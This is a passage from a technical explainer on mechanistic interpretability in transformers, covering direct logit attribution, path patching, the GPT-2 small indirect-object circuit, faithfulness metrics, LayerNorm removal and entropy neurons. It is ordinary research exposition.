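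*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) combined the comparison with direct logit attribution. In its example, "A report about the Impressionists" should continue with "has" rather than "have", because the verb has to agree with "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. The paper's method, ALTI-Logit, splits each attention layer's contribution to the logit difference by the position it came from. In the middle of the model, though, the stream at one position already contains information from several words, so the method also estimates how much of each word is there. If one position contributes 10 to a logit and half its content comes from "upon", and another contributes 4 and a quarter of its content comes from "upon", then "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6.

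ALTI-Logit attributes the preference for "has" over "have" to "report". Three older methods missed "report" on the same sentence and disagreed with one another. Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether each method ranked the grammatically decisive word first, with a score of 1 meaning it always did. On sentences with a distracting noun before the verb, ALTI-Logit scored 0.949 for GPT-2 small, against 0.617 for the best older method and 0.488 for random ranking. But on sentences such as "Even Danielle also leaves", where the alternative to "also" is "ever", it scored 0.417, worse than random (0.599). These tests also assume that the model relies on the same word as a grammarian would. Ferrando and colleagues recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool, to be used alongside other methods.

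"Have" is a good alternative because it differs from "has" in little except number. To see what a bad alternative would do, suppose a component adds 4.5 to "has", 4 to "have" and nothing to "banana". Its score is 0.5 against "have" and 4.5 against "banana". In general,

score against "banana" = score against "have" + (amount added to "have" − amount added to "banana")

The term in brackets is 4 here. It covers everything that makes "have" more suitable than "banana" at this point: the sentence needs a verb, "have" is a much more common word, and the text hasn't mentioned fruit. None of this has to do with singular and plural, so with "banana" as the alternative, the highest scores could easily go to components that ignore "report".

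"Was" would also be a plausible alternative, but it is singular, so comparing it with "has" would measure the choice of verb rather than agreement. The alternative can also be a punctuation mark. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) compares the token for an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, with the full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The study keeps only pairs of prompts on which the model's top choices are clearly opposite. In general, a good test of an alternative is whether the model correctly predicts it on a very similar prompt.

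Changing the comparison also changes which components matter, so a low score in one comparison is no reason to ignore a component in another. MLP layers contribute almost nothing directly to the choice between two names in GPT-2 small, but Ferrando and colleagues found individual MLP neurons that consistently help choose between singular and plural forms. For example, one neuron in a late layer favours "movie" over "movies" after "William described this".

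### When several wrong answers are plausible

A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong answers, and there may be no reason to pick one of them. We can then subtract the average of their logits:

logit(right) − average logit of the wrong answers

Subtracting the average logit of the three wrong answers gives the average of the three separate logit differences. The result still splits exactly into contributions from each component, because the average of the three wrong tokens' unembedding vectors replaces the single wrong token's vector. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the right answer against the average of all four options, to catch components that help by lowering the wrong ones. Including the right answer in the average multiplies every score by three quarters, so the ranking stays the same.

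An average over the wrong answers can still hide differences between them. If a component raises one wrong answer's logit by 3 and lowers another's by 3, the average doesn't change. With only a few wrong answers, it's better to report each right-wrong pair as well.

Dahiya and Blondin used a stricter measure, which subtracts the repeated name's logit or an unrelated third name's, whichever is higher. In the early 160-million-parameter model, they took 21 heads that had been favouring the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from other prompts. This improved the ordinary logit difference by 0.804 but the stricter margin by only 0.501. In the billion-parameter model, a similar replacement improved the difference by 0.381 and the margin by 0.139, too little to rule out chance. So part of the apparent gain for the right name was only a drop in the repeated name's logit.

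Some prompts have several right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", any number above 23 is correct. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the acceptable endings and subtracts the total for the unacceptable ones. This difference is a sensible measure of behaviour, but it doesn't split exactly among components. For direct logit attribution, one could compare the average logits of the two groups, though that gives an unlikely year as much weight as a likely one.

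### Logit difference, single logit or probability

Only logits, and sums or differences of them, split exactly into one contribution per component. Researchers can record any change in the output with activation patching, so most comparisons of these measures come from patching experiments.

The right token's logit alone includes the shared part, but it leaves out any effect on the wrong token's logit. In the fully trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, head L8H9 attends almost entirely to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with an average, the logit difference fell by 2.66. Attribution to the right name's logit wouldn't show that the head lowers the wrong one. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a single logit back through the model, lists suppressive heads among the things its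 method misses.

Probability is easier to understand, but how much it changes for a given logit change depends heavily on where it starts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Because log-probability hardly moves near certainty, *Forbidden Facts* (2023) suggests using the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). When the probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, log-probability rises by only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by about 9.2. The log-odds compare the right token with all other tokens, so they don't require choosing a wrong token, but they don't split exactly across components either.

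Zhang and Nanda tested logit difference against probability on GPT-2 small in 2023. They ran 500 prompts with the names swapped so that the original answer became wrong, restored one head's original output at a time, and flagged heads with unusually large effects. With either measure, they found one of the three name mover heads. With logit difference, they also found both negative name mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, but with probability they missed L11H10. The original answer's probability averaged only 0.03 after the swap, so no head could lower it by more than that. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the drop of about 0.027 needed to flag a head. When they instead used prompts with three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they missed both negative heads with probability but still found them with logit difference.

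The choice of measure also changed how important the last token of the subject appeared in a second experiment, which used factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the larger GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs at that token had 4.33 times as much effect as restoring them at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

Later work has mostly kept the logit difference where it applies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as the general recommendation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses it whenever the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and uses a difference in probabilities for other tasks. That paper also tried KL divergence, which measures how much the whole list of probabilities has changed, so it needs no alternative token. The result was infinite for one Pythia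 model because the software rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions. Logits show which components push an answer down, and probabilities help distinguish a change in the answers from a change in every token's logit.

The logit difference has its own weakness in patching experiments. If a model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer, almost any damage will make it less sure, and the difference will rise as though the model had improved. In Dahiya and Blondin's early Pythia model, replacing the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with values from a prompt without the repetition raised the logit difference by 0.953. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised the difference almost as much, by 0.920.

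## The full circuit for the task: what direct attribution misses

Direct scores pick out a few heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. These heads copy or suppress whichever name they attend to, but the scores don't show why they attend to "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues found out why by working backwards from the logits, one group of heads at a time. They aimed to explain the model's mean logit difference of 3.56. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, listed here with the position in the sentence where each class acts.

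| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | word after the first "John" | Record which word came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
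| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | Raise the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | Lower the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The S stands for "subject", the name that the second clause repeats. Half of the 26 heads are in layers 0 to 8. They determine which name the later heads copy, but a direct score captures very little of this effect.

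### Path patching

Copying a head's output from one run into another doesn't show whether the head writes to the logits itself or works through some later component, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these routes. It measures how one head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the input to some later heads. It takes four runs of the model:

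1. Run a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Amy went to the shops, Dan gave the bag to", and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence and save every head's output again.
3. Run the original sentence with the sender's output from run 1 and all other heads' outputs from run 2. Let the MLP layers and the normalisation recompute, and save what arrives at the receiver.
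4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the input saved in run 3, and let everything after it recompute.

The drop in the logit difference from run 2 to run 4 measures how important the path is. No other head's output can change in run 3, so the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers.

When the receiver is the final stream, the result is a direct effect, but a broader one than direct logit attribution measures. Apart from a small change in the final scale,

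drop = sender's score on the original sentence − its score with unrelated names + fall in the scores of later MLP layers

The second term should be close to zero on average, because copying "Dan" favours neither "Mary" nor "John". The third is small for this task because the MLP layers contribute little directly to the choice between the names. This leaves roughly the direct score, so the two methods give similar results for the main heads. If later MLP layers converted a head's output into the answer, the third term could be large and the two methods would give different results.

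The methods also agreed in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studied a task about years. The paper scored components, including single MLP neurons, by multiplying their outputs by the unembedding vectors. It then measured direct effects by path patching, and the two sets of results differed only in magnitude.

Neither method shows what a head does with other words. Wang and colleagues tested this with the copying tests described earlier and by running the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Most heads in the three name mover classes affected the logit of the next token in the repeat, and the negative heads lowered it. So these heads have a wider copying role, and "name mover" describes what they do on this task.

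### Where the signal is before layer 9

Like direct logit attribution, path patching into the logits misses the heads that act at the second "John", because run 3 holds fixed the later heads that would carry their output to the last position. The TransformerLens notebook avoids this problem by using ordinary activation patching, which lets the later heads' outputs change.

Nanda could reuse the eight prompts because each pair contains the two versions needed. Giving the model "Mary gave the bag to" while still counting "Mary" as the right answer changes the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. A patch that fully restores the original answer therefore raises the difference by 7.10 logits.

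The first experiment copies the whole residual stream at one position, at the start of one layer, and repeats this for all 12 layers and 15 positions. Part of the result is certain in advance. The two prompts differ only in the second name, so copying the stream there before layer 0 has the same effect as changing the name and must restore the answer. Copying the finished stream at the last position would also have to restore it. The experiment shows that the information moves from the second name to the final "to" in layers 7 and 8. Up to layer 7, only the second name's position matters, and afterwards only the final "to" does.

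Nanda next copied the output of one layer at a time. Attention layers 7 and 8 had a large effect at the last position, although neither adds much directly to the logit difference. Only the first MLP layer had much effect. Nanda suspects that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 small. If so, it would matter on any task, wherever the two prompts contain different words.

Copying single heads then revealed seven that the direct scores had not singled out. To see how they work, Nanda separated each head's attention pattern, which determines where it reads, from its values, the information it reads there.

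| Heads | Copying the pattern | Copying the values | Attention | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | Large effect | Little effect | Second name to its first copy, or to the word after that | Zero |
| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Little effect | Large effect | "to" to the second name | Small |
| L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | Large effect | Little effect | "to" to the right name | Large |

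The middle heads read from the second name in both versions of the prompt, but the information there differs. The early and late heads read from different places in the two versions. These heads' values could hardly have mattered in this experiment, because they read mostly from the first clause. That clause is the same in both prompts, and later words can't affect it.

For the same reason, these prompts can't be used to find out what L2H2 and L4H11 do. Both heads write just after the first "John", where the two runs are identical, so copying their output there changes nothing. Nor can the prompts be used to find components that help determine whether the next word should be a name, because it should be a name in both versions. Nanda recommends trying several kinds of prompt pair. Even then, activation patching identifies the important components but not how they connect.

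### From the second "John" to the last word

Wang and colleagues found the connections by moving the receiver of their path patching further back. An attention head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each position it can read. It then adds up the value vectors from those positions, weighted by attention. The name movers' values carry the names, and the key at "Mary" can't contain anything about the second "John", which comes later. So information about the repeat most likely enters through the query at the final "to".

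Wang and colleagues identified L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 by patching paths into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads normally steer the name movers' attention away from "John", which is why they are called S-inhibition heads. On average, they give 0.51 of their own attention to the second "John".

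These heads could be passing on either of two things: which name to avoid, or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping "John and Mary" for "Mary and John" in the first clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves John as the repeated name. Using unrelated names in the same places keeps the position signal and makes the name signal irrelevant. These are the logit differences for all six combinations:

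| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of about 7% of the original difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 if the name is unrelated. The position signal is more than twice as strong as the name signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two "John" tokens rather than a fixed place in the text, because replacing the heads' outputs with those from sentences with longer openings barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56).

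Reversing both signals moves the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, a swing of 6.71. The highest direct score in the model is 2.99, for L9H9. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the swing comes from giving four heads misleading outputs, while the score measures what one head adds. Still, ranking components by direct score alone would place these four heads far too low.

Wang and colleagues then looked for heads at the second "John" that feed into the S-inhibition heads' values. They found L0H1 and L3H0, which attend to the first "John", and L5H5 and L6H9, which attend to the word after it. Patching these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with other names in the same positions caused less than 8%. These early heads therefore pass on the position of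 the first "John" but almost no information about the name itself. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from the second "John", which they already attend to.

L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads, which normally continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and then "Harry" again, such a head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. It finds "Potter" using a previous token head, which has recorded there that the word before it was "Harry". In the sentence about the shops, the word after the first "John" is "and", which is not a useful prediction. Nanda guesses that the model reuses induction heads here because they respond only when a word has occurred before.

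When the model reaches the second "John", L3H0 attends to the first one and records its position. L8H6 copies that position information to the final "to". L9H9 then gives little attention to the first "John" and copies "Mary". The weakest part of this account is the position signal. Wang and colleagues didn't check in the weights that the duplicate token heads copy positions, or work out how an induction head's output acts as a position signal.

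Larger models also seem to pass the information from the repeated name to the last word. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The method finds a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the information for the task, rather than naming heads. Directions at the last token alone were enough to control the answer, but removing them left the model's behaviour largely intact, so Schiffman added a second set at the repeated name. The repeated name mattered a quarter to half of the way through the layers, and the last token about three quarters to seven eighths. In a twelve-layer model, that would be roughly layers 3 to 6 and 9 to 10.

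Schiffman measured how reliably each model preferred the right name on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Keeping only the two sets of directions gave a score above 0.99 on new sentences and names, and removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69. Reversing either set alone gave a score below 0.07, so a change at the repeated name was enough to make the models choose the wrong person. A linear formula fitted to ordinary runs also predicted 61% to 87% of the change in the last token's directions after a swap at the repeated name. These results are good evidence that the two stages are general, but they don't show that the other models use the same kinds of heads.

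### How much the 26 heads explain

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. L3H0, for instance, kept its real output only at the second "John". The MLP layers ran normally. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's.

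A circuit can come close to the full model while leaving out relevant heads, so this result doesn't mean that the circuit contains 87% of the relevant parts. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the negative or backup heads, came even closer to the full model, within about 0.1 logits. Some of the heads it leaves out help the right answer and others hurt it, so the errors can cancel.

A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two. If the circuit includes everything relevant, the two should stay close whichever heads are removed. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

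The 87% also depends on how one removes the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with several reasonable variations. They got lower figures when they used outputs from a single other sentence instead of averages, and when they removed heads at every position. They also tried cutting individual connections between components, the method that best fits Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. This gave a median well above 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

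Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many single sentences, with a few results in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such percentages can occur when the full model's difference is close to zero. The researchers recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

The mean also hides some of the model's mistakes. The forum post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* describes running GPT-2 small on all of the about 9 million sentences that the original templates can produce when the repeated name comes first. The wrong name had the higher logit in about 125,000 of them (1.348%).

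### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step procedure: list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. If the model followed this procedure, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. They tested this by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk. As a control, they replaced "Mary" with "John" in the inserted sentence.

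| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| "John" once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| "Mary" once more | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause, so repeating "Mary" does harm performance, as expected from the circuit. But the model still scores "Mary" higher in more than three quarters of these sentences, even though the three-step procedure would have no name left to output in any of them.

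Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the full GPT-2 small model with Wang and colleagues' circuit on sentences that mention the right name once, twice or three times before the blank. In their example, the words "Mary was happy" come just before John gives someone a drink, and GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

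| Mentions of the right name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the test removes the other heads. The circuit keeps its repeat-detecting heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces their outputs with averages, which removes the signal that her name also occurs twice. This makes the task easier for the circuit than for the full model. To explain how the full model handles these sentences, Nainani and colleagues kept all 26 heads and added 10 or 20 connections. The heads therefore seem to be the right ones, but the three-step summary is too simple.

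How much the repetition matters depends on the wording. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests sentences in which the second "Mary" is part of a place name, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", against the same sentences with "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, repeating "Mary" lowered the mean logit difference by only 0.23, and the share of sentences with the right name ahead fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The fall in logit difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation between pairs, 0.84.

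At the extra "Mary", the duplicate token heads gave 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention to the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none at "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". In Wang and colleagues' sentences, where Mary has a good day, these heads also attended to the second "Mary", and the model made many more mistakes. One explanation for both results is that a repeated name loses the name movers' attention only if the S-inhibition heads read the signal at its second occurrence.

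The evidence for this is still thin. The forum post includes no patching experiments, and attention patterns don't show what information the heads passed on. One could test the idea by copying the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the "Cedar Park" sentences into the "Mary had a good day" sentences. If the explanation is right, most of the lost logit difference should return.

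## GPT-2 without normalisation layers: how exact the attribution is

Direct logit attribution treats the scale S of the final normalisation as fixed, although removing a component would change S. Researchers have measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small and then eliminated it by fine-tuning the model to work without normalisation.

### How removing a component changes the scale

Write u for u_correct − u_alternative. Leaving out the biases, the logit difference is D = x · u / S and a component's score is A = c · u / S. Removing the component leaves x − c in the stream and changes the scale to S′. If nothing else reacts, the new difference is

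(x − c) · u / S′ = (S / S′)(D − A)

The score alone predicts D − A, which is right only if S′ equals S. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the equivalent formula for a single logit and find that removing a head usually makes the scale smaller, so everything left in the stream contributes slightly more to the logits. In their example, S / S′ is 1.02 and two tokens are 10 logits apart, so the rescaling alone adds 0.2 to the gap. This matters because direct effects above 1 are often significant.

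The invented model from the first section makes the error easier to see. It had a fixed S of 1. Suppose it has an RMSNorm instead, so that S is the root mean square of the two numbers in the stream:

| Removed | Stream left | Scale | Predicted difference, with S fixed | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.5, 1.7) | 2.14 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Head A | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.92 | −0.33 | −0.76 |
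| Head B | (3, 1.5) | 2.37 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MLP layer | (1.5, 0.7) | 1.17 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Removing the MLP layer nearly doubles the logit difference, although its score is zero. This effect is larger than that of removing head B, which has a score of −0.33. Ranking components by score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the effect of removing them. The errors are this large because each component makes up much of a very short stream. In a real model, a single head changes the scale far less.

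In every row, though, the predicted and actual differences have the same sign. S and S′ are both positive, so changing the scale affects only the size of the lead, and the sign of D − A determines which word is ahead.

The exception is a model with bias terms, which the normalisation doesn't divide. Suppose the stream's part puts "Mary" ahead by 0.95 and the biases put "John" ahead by 1, so "John" leads by 0.05 overall. If S shrinks by a tenth, the stream's part grows to 1.06 and "Mary" leads instead. This could happen in GPT-2 small only when the two names are nearly tied, since the constant in its final LayerNorm raises "John" over "Mary" by about 1. Changes in the output of later components can reverse the order much more easily.

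### Taking the division out of GPT-2

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average at that point in training, so that each LayerNorm has only linear steps.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and let the model adapt in between. They fine-tuned on OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data. In GPT-2 small, they started with the MLP layers at step 20, then did the attention layers, replaced the final normalisation at step 104, and continued training to step 300. This took about an hour and a half on one GPU, and 26 hours for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They also added a penalty that kept the scale of the stream similar at every position. An earlier version without this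 penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

The table gives each model's loss on OpenWebText, which is the average of −log(probability) for the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with normalisation | Fine-tuned, without normalisation | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
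| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The increase in loss from removing normalisation is measured between the two fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning on this text lowers the loss by itself. An increase of 0.067 means that GPT-2 small typically gives the actual next token about 6.5% less probability than it would with normalisation. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this increase.

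GPT-2 XL without normalisation also failed badly on three of 10,000 sequences from The Pile, a broader collection of texts, which raised its average loss there to 130. These sequences contained tokens, such as tabs, or combinations of tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data. Normalisation would probably have prevented such extreme losses, since it keeps an unusually long stream vector from producing enormous logits.

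Baroni and colleagues then compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. To measure the true effect, they subtracted one head's output from the final stream, recalculated the final normalisation and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The error is the average gap between the attribution score and the true effect, as a percentage of the average size of the true effect.

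| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned, with normalisation | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned, without normalisation | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero follows from the formula, because with a fixed scale, S / S′ is 1 and the score is exact. The result mainly confirms that the researchers removed the division properly. It is consistent with the proof by McGrath and colleagues that the score equals the direct effect, because their definition of a direct effect holds the scale fixed.

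The 49% is more informative, but it applies to single logits. By the formula, the error in a score is

(S / S′ − 1) × (the logit or logit difference that remains without the component)

In the sentence about the milk, GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a lead over "John" of 2.74. If removing a minor head made S / S′ equal to 1.02, the error would be about 0.36 in the logit for "Mary" but about 0.05 in the lead. Many heads contribute less than 0.36 to a logit, which may be why the average error was so large. Subtracting the wrong word's logit should reduce the absolute error, although Baroni and colleagues did not test logit differences.

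Removing normalisation did not make it easier to predict how later components react. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching without running every patch. On 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type, its estimates were no more accurate in the model without normalisation. The errors probably come from other nonlinear steps, such as those in attention and the MLP layers.

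Baroni and colleagues advise caution about studying the modified models in place of the originals, because the two differ internally. In GPT-2 medium, the stream vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalisation, compared with 300 to 500 without it.

The paper's conference version has a narrower title, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Later studies have repeated the removal in other small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase in loss of only 0.0087 for a model of about GPT-2's size with a different attention function. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out normalisation while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch. Their default method keeps the final normalisation, which is the only source of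 error in direct logit attribution, so that error is unchanged.

Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalisation is the hardest to remove. It stops a model from reducing its loss just by making the final stream vector longer. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can reduce its loss by making all its logits larger, so the logits grow rapidly. A penalty on the length of the stream vector mostly prevented this. The models with no normalisation at all then had a loss about 0.8% to 1.8% higher than ordinary ones.

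Some newer models have an additional normalisation. OLMo-3 normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream, so a head's raw output isn't what the stream receives. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that when this step was ignored in splitting what OLMo-3-7B-Instruct writes along a direction linked to refusing requests, the parts added up to 3.05 times the true total. An automatic check missed the error because it only flagged totals that were too low. Multiplying each part by the gain of its layer's normalisation and dividing by the scale from the same run corrects the error exactly. Without this correction, some layers can count for too much relative to others, so even the sign of a logit difference could be wrong.

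### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons use the final division. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier named them entropy neurons and suggested that they regulate the entropy of a prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible tokens.

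These neurons write in directions nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its stream. Writing along one of them lengthens the stream vector and so increases S, and dividing by a larger S shrinks all the logits together. If a neuron increased S by 10%, Mary's lead of 2.74 would fall to 2.49, and the odds in her favour would drop from about 15.5 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The neuron's own score would still be about zero, but the scores of all the other components would each be about 9% smaller.

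To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the final scale change in response and then holding it fixed. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

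One of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 in layer 11, makes the model less confident. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where models tend to be very sure of the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above its usual level on such text, entropy fell by up to 70%. Three induction heads, including L5H5 and L6H9, drive this activity. Those two heads also detect the repeated name in the Mary-and-John circuit, so a head can help to choose the name and affect the size of its lead through the normalisation scale.

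Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons write directly to the logits, so their effect does appear in the scores. They can also change which word has the higher logit, for example by favouring the more common name.

The models without normalisation confirmed that entropy neurons depend on normalisation to work. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in all their versions of GPT-2 medium. Fixing all three at their average activations in the original model lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. Without normalisation, neither changed. The modified model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. This is only partly because the entropy neurons stopped working, since the other components also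 have to work without normalised inputs.

Entropy neurons may do more than regulate confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where a prompt contradicts something a model learned in training. Setting entropy neurons to their average activations made the model switch from one source to the other more often than doing the same to random neurons. Rescaling the logits alone would rarely change the answer, so the neurons' small direct effects on the logits may also matter when two answers are close.

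### Credit for stretching the stream

The opposite error can also occur, where a component has a large score but its output has no effect. Suppose a component's output points in exactly the same direction as the final stream. It makes the stream vector longer, but the normalisation divides out the extra length, so the logits are the same with or without it. Its score is still positive whenever the right word has a higher logit than the wrong one.

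*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) identified this problem in VideoMamba, a family of video models that label clips with actions such as "playing tennis". These models are not transformers, but their blocks also add to a residual stream, which is normalised before the final scores. Trędowicz and colleagues argue that the usual direction, here the weight vector for a label, correctly splits the value of the logit but does not show what the logit is sensitive to. The sensitive direction is the part of that vector at right angles to the stream. The part parallel to the stream, which they remove, is 32–44% as long as the original vector.

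For a logit difference, the same correction gives

corrected score = A − f × D, where f = (c · x) / (x · x)

Here f is the component's share of the stream's length, and the shares of all components add up to 1. (With LayerNorm, one subtracts the mean from c and x first.) A component that only stretches the stream has A = f × D, so its corrected score is zero. When a component is small, the exact result for removing it reduces to this formula. In the invented model, the formula changes head B's score from −0.33 to −0.29, closer to its true contribution of −0.26.

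For head A, though, the corrected score is less accurate than the plain one. The plain score is 0.70, the corrected score is 0.46, and the actual loss from removing the head is 1.14. The correction assumes that a component barely changes the stream, but head A supplies 64% of the stream's length. This is also a practical problem in VideoMamba, where a typical block moves the stream by 24% of its length and the first block moves it by 97%.

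Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the sensitive direction along the straight line from the stream before each block to the stream after it. Each block's contribution then equals the change it makes to the normalised logit. For whole blocks, this is the same as subtracting each reading of the ordinary logit lens from the next. The averaged direction also lets them split that change among the parts of a block.

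In the invented model, the successive readings are 1.03 after head A, 0.68 after head B and 0.37 after the MLP layer. The MLP layer, whose plain score is zero, now gets −0.31. This credits it with shrinking Mary's lead, but the amount depends on the order of the components. If the MLP layer came before head B, it would get −0.40.

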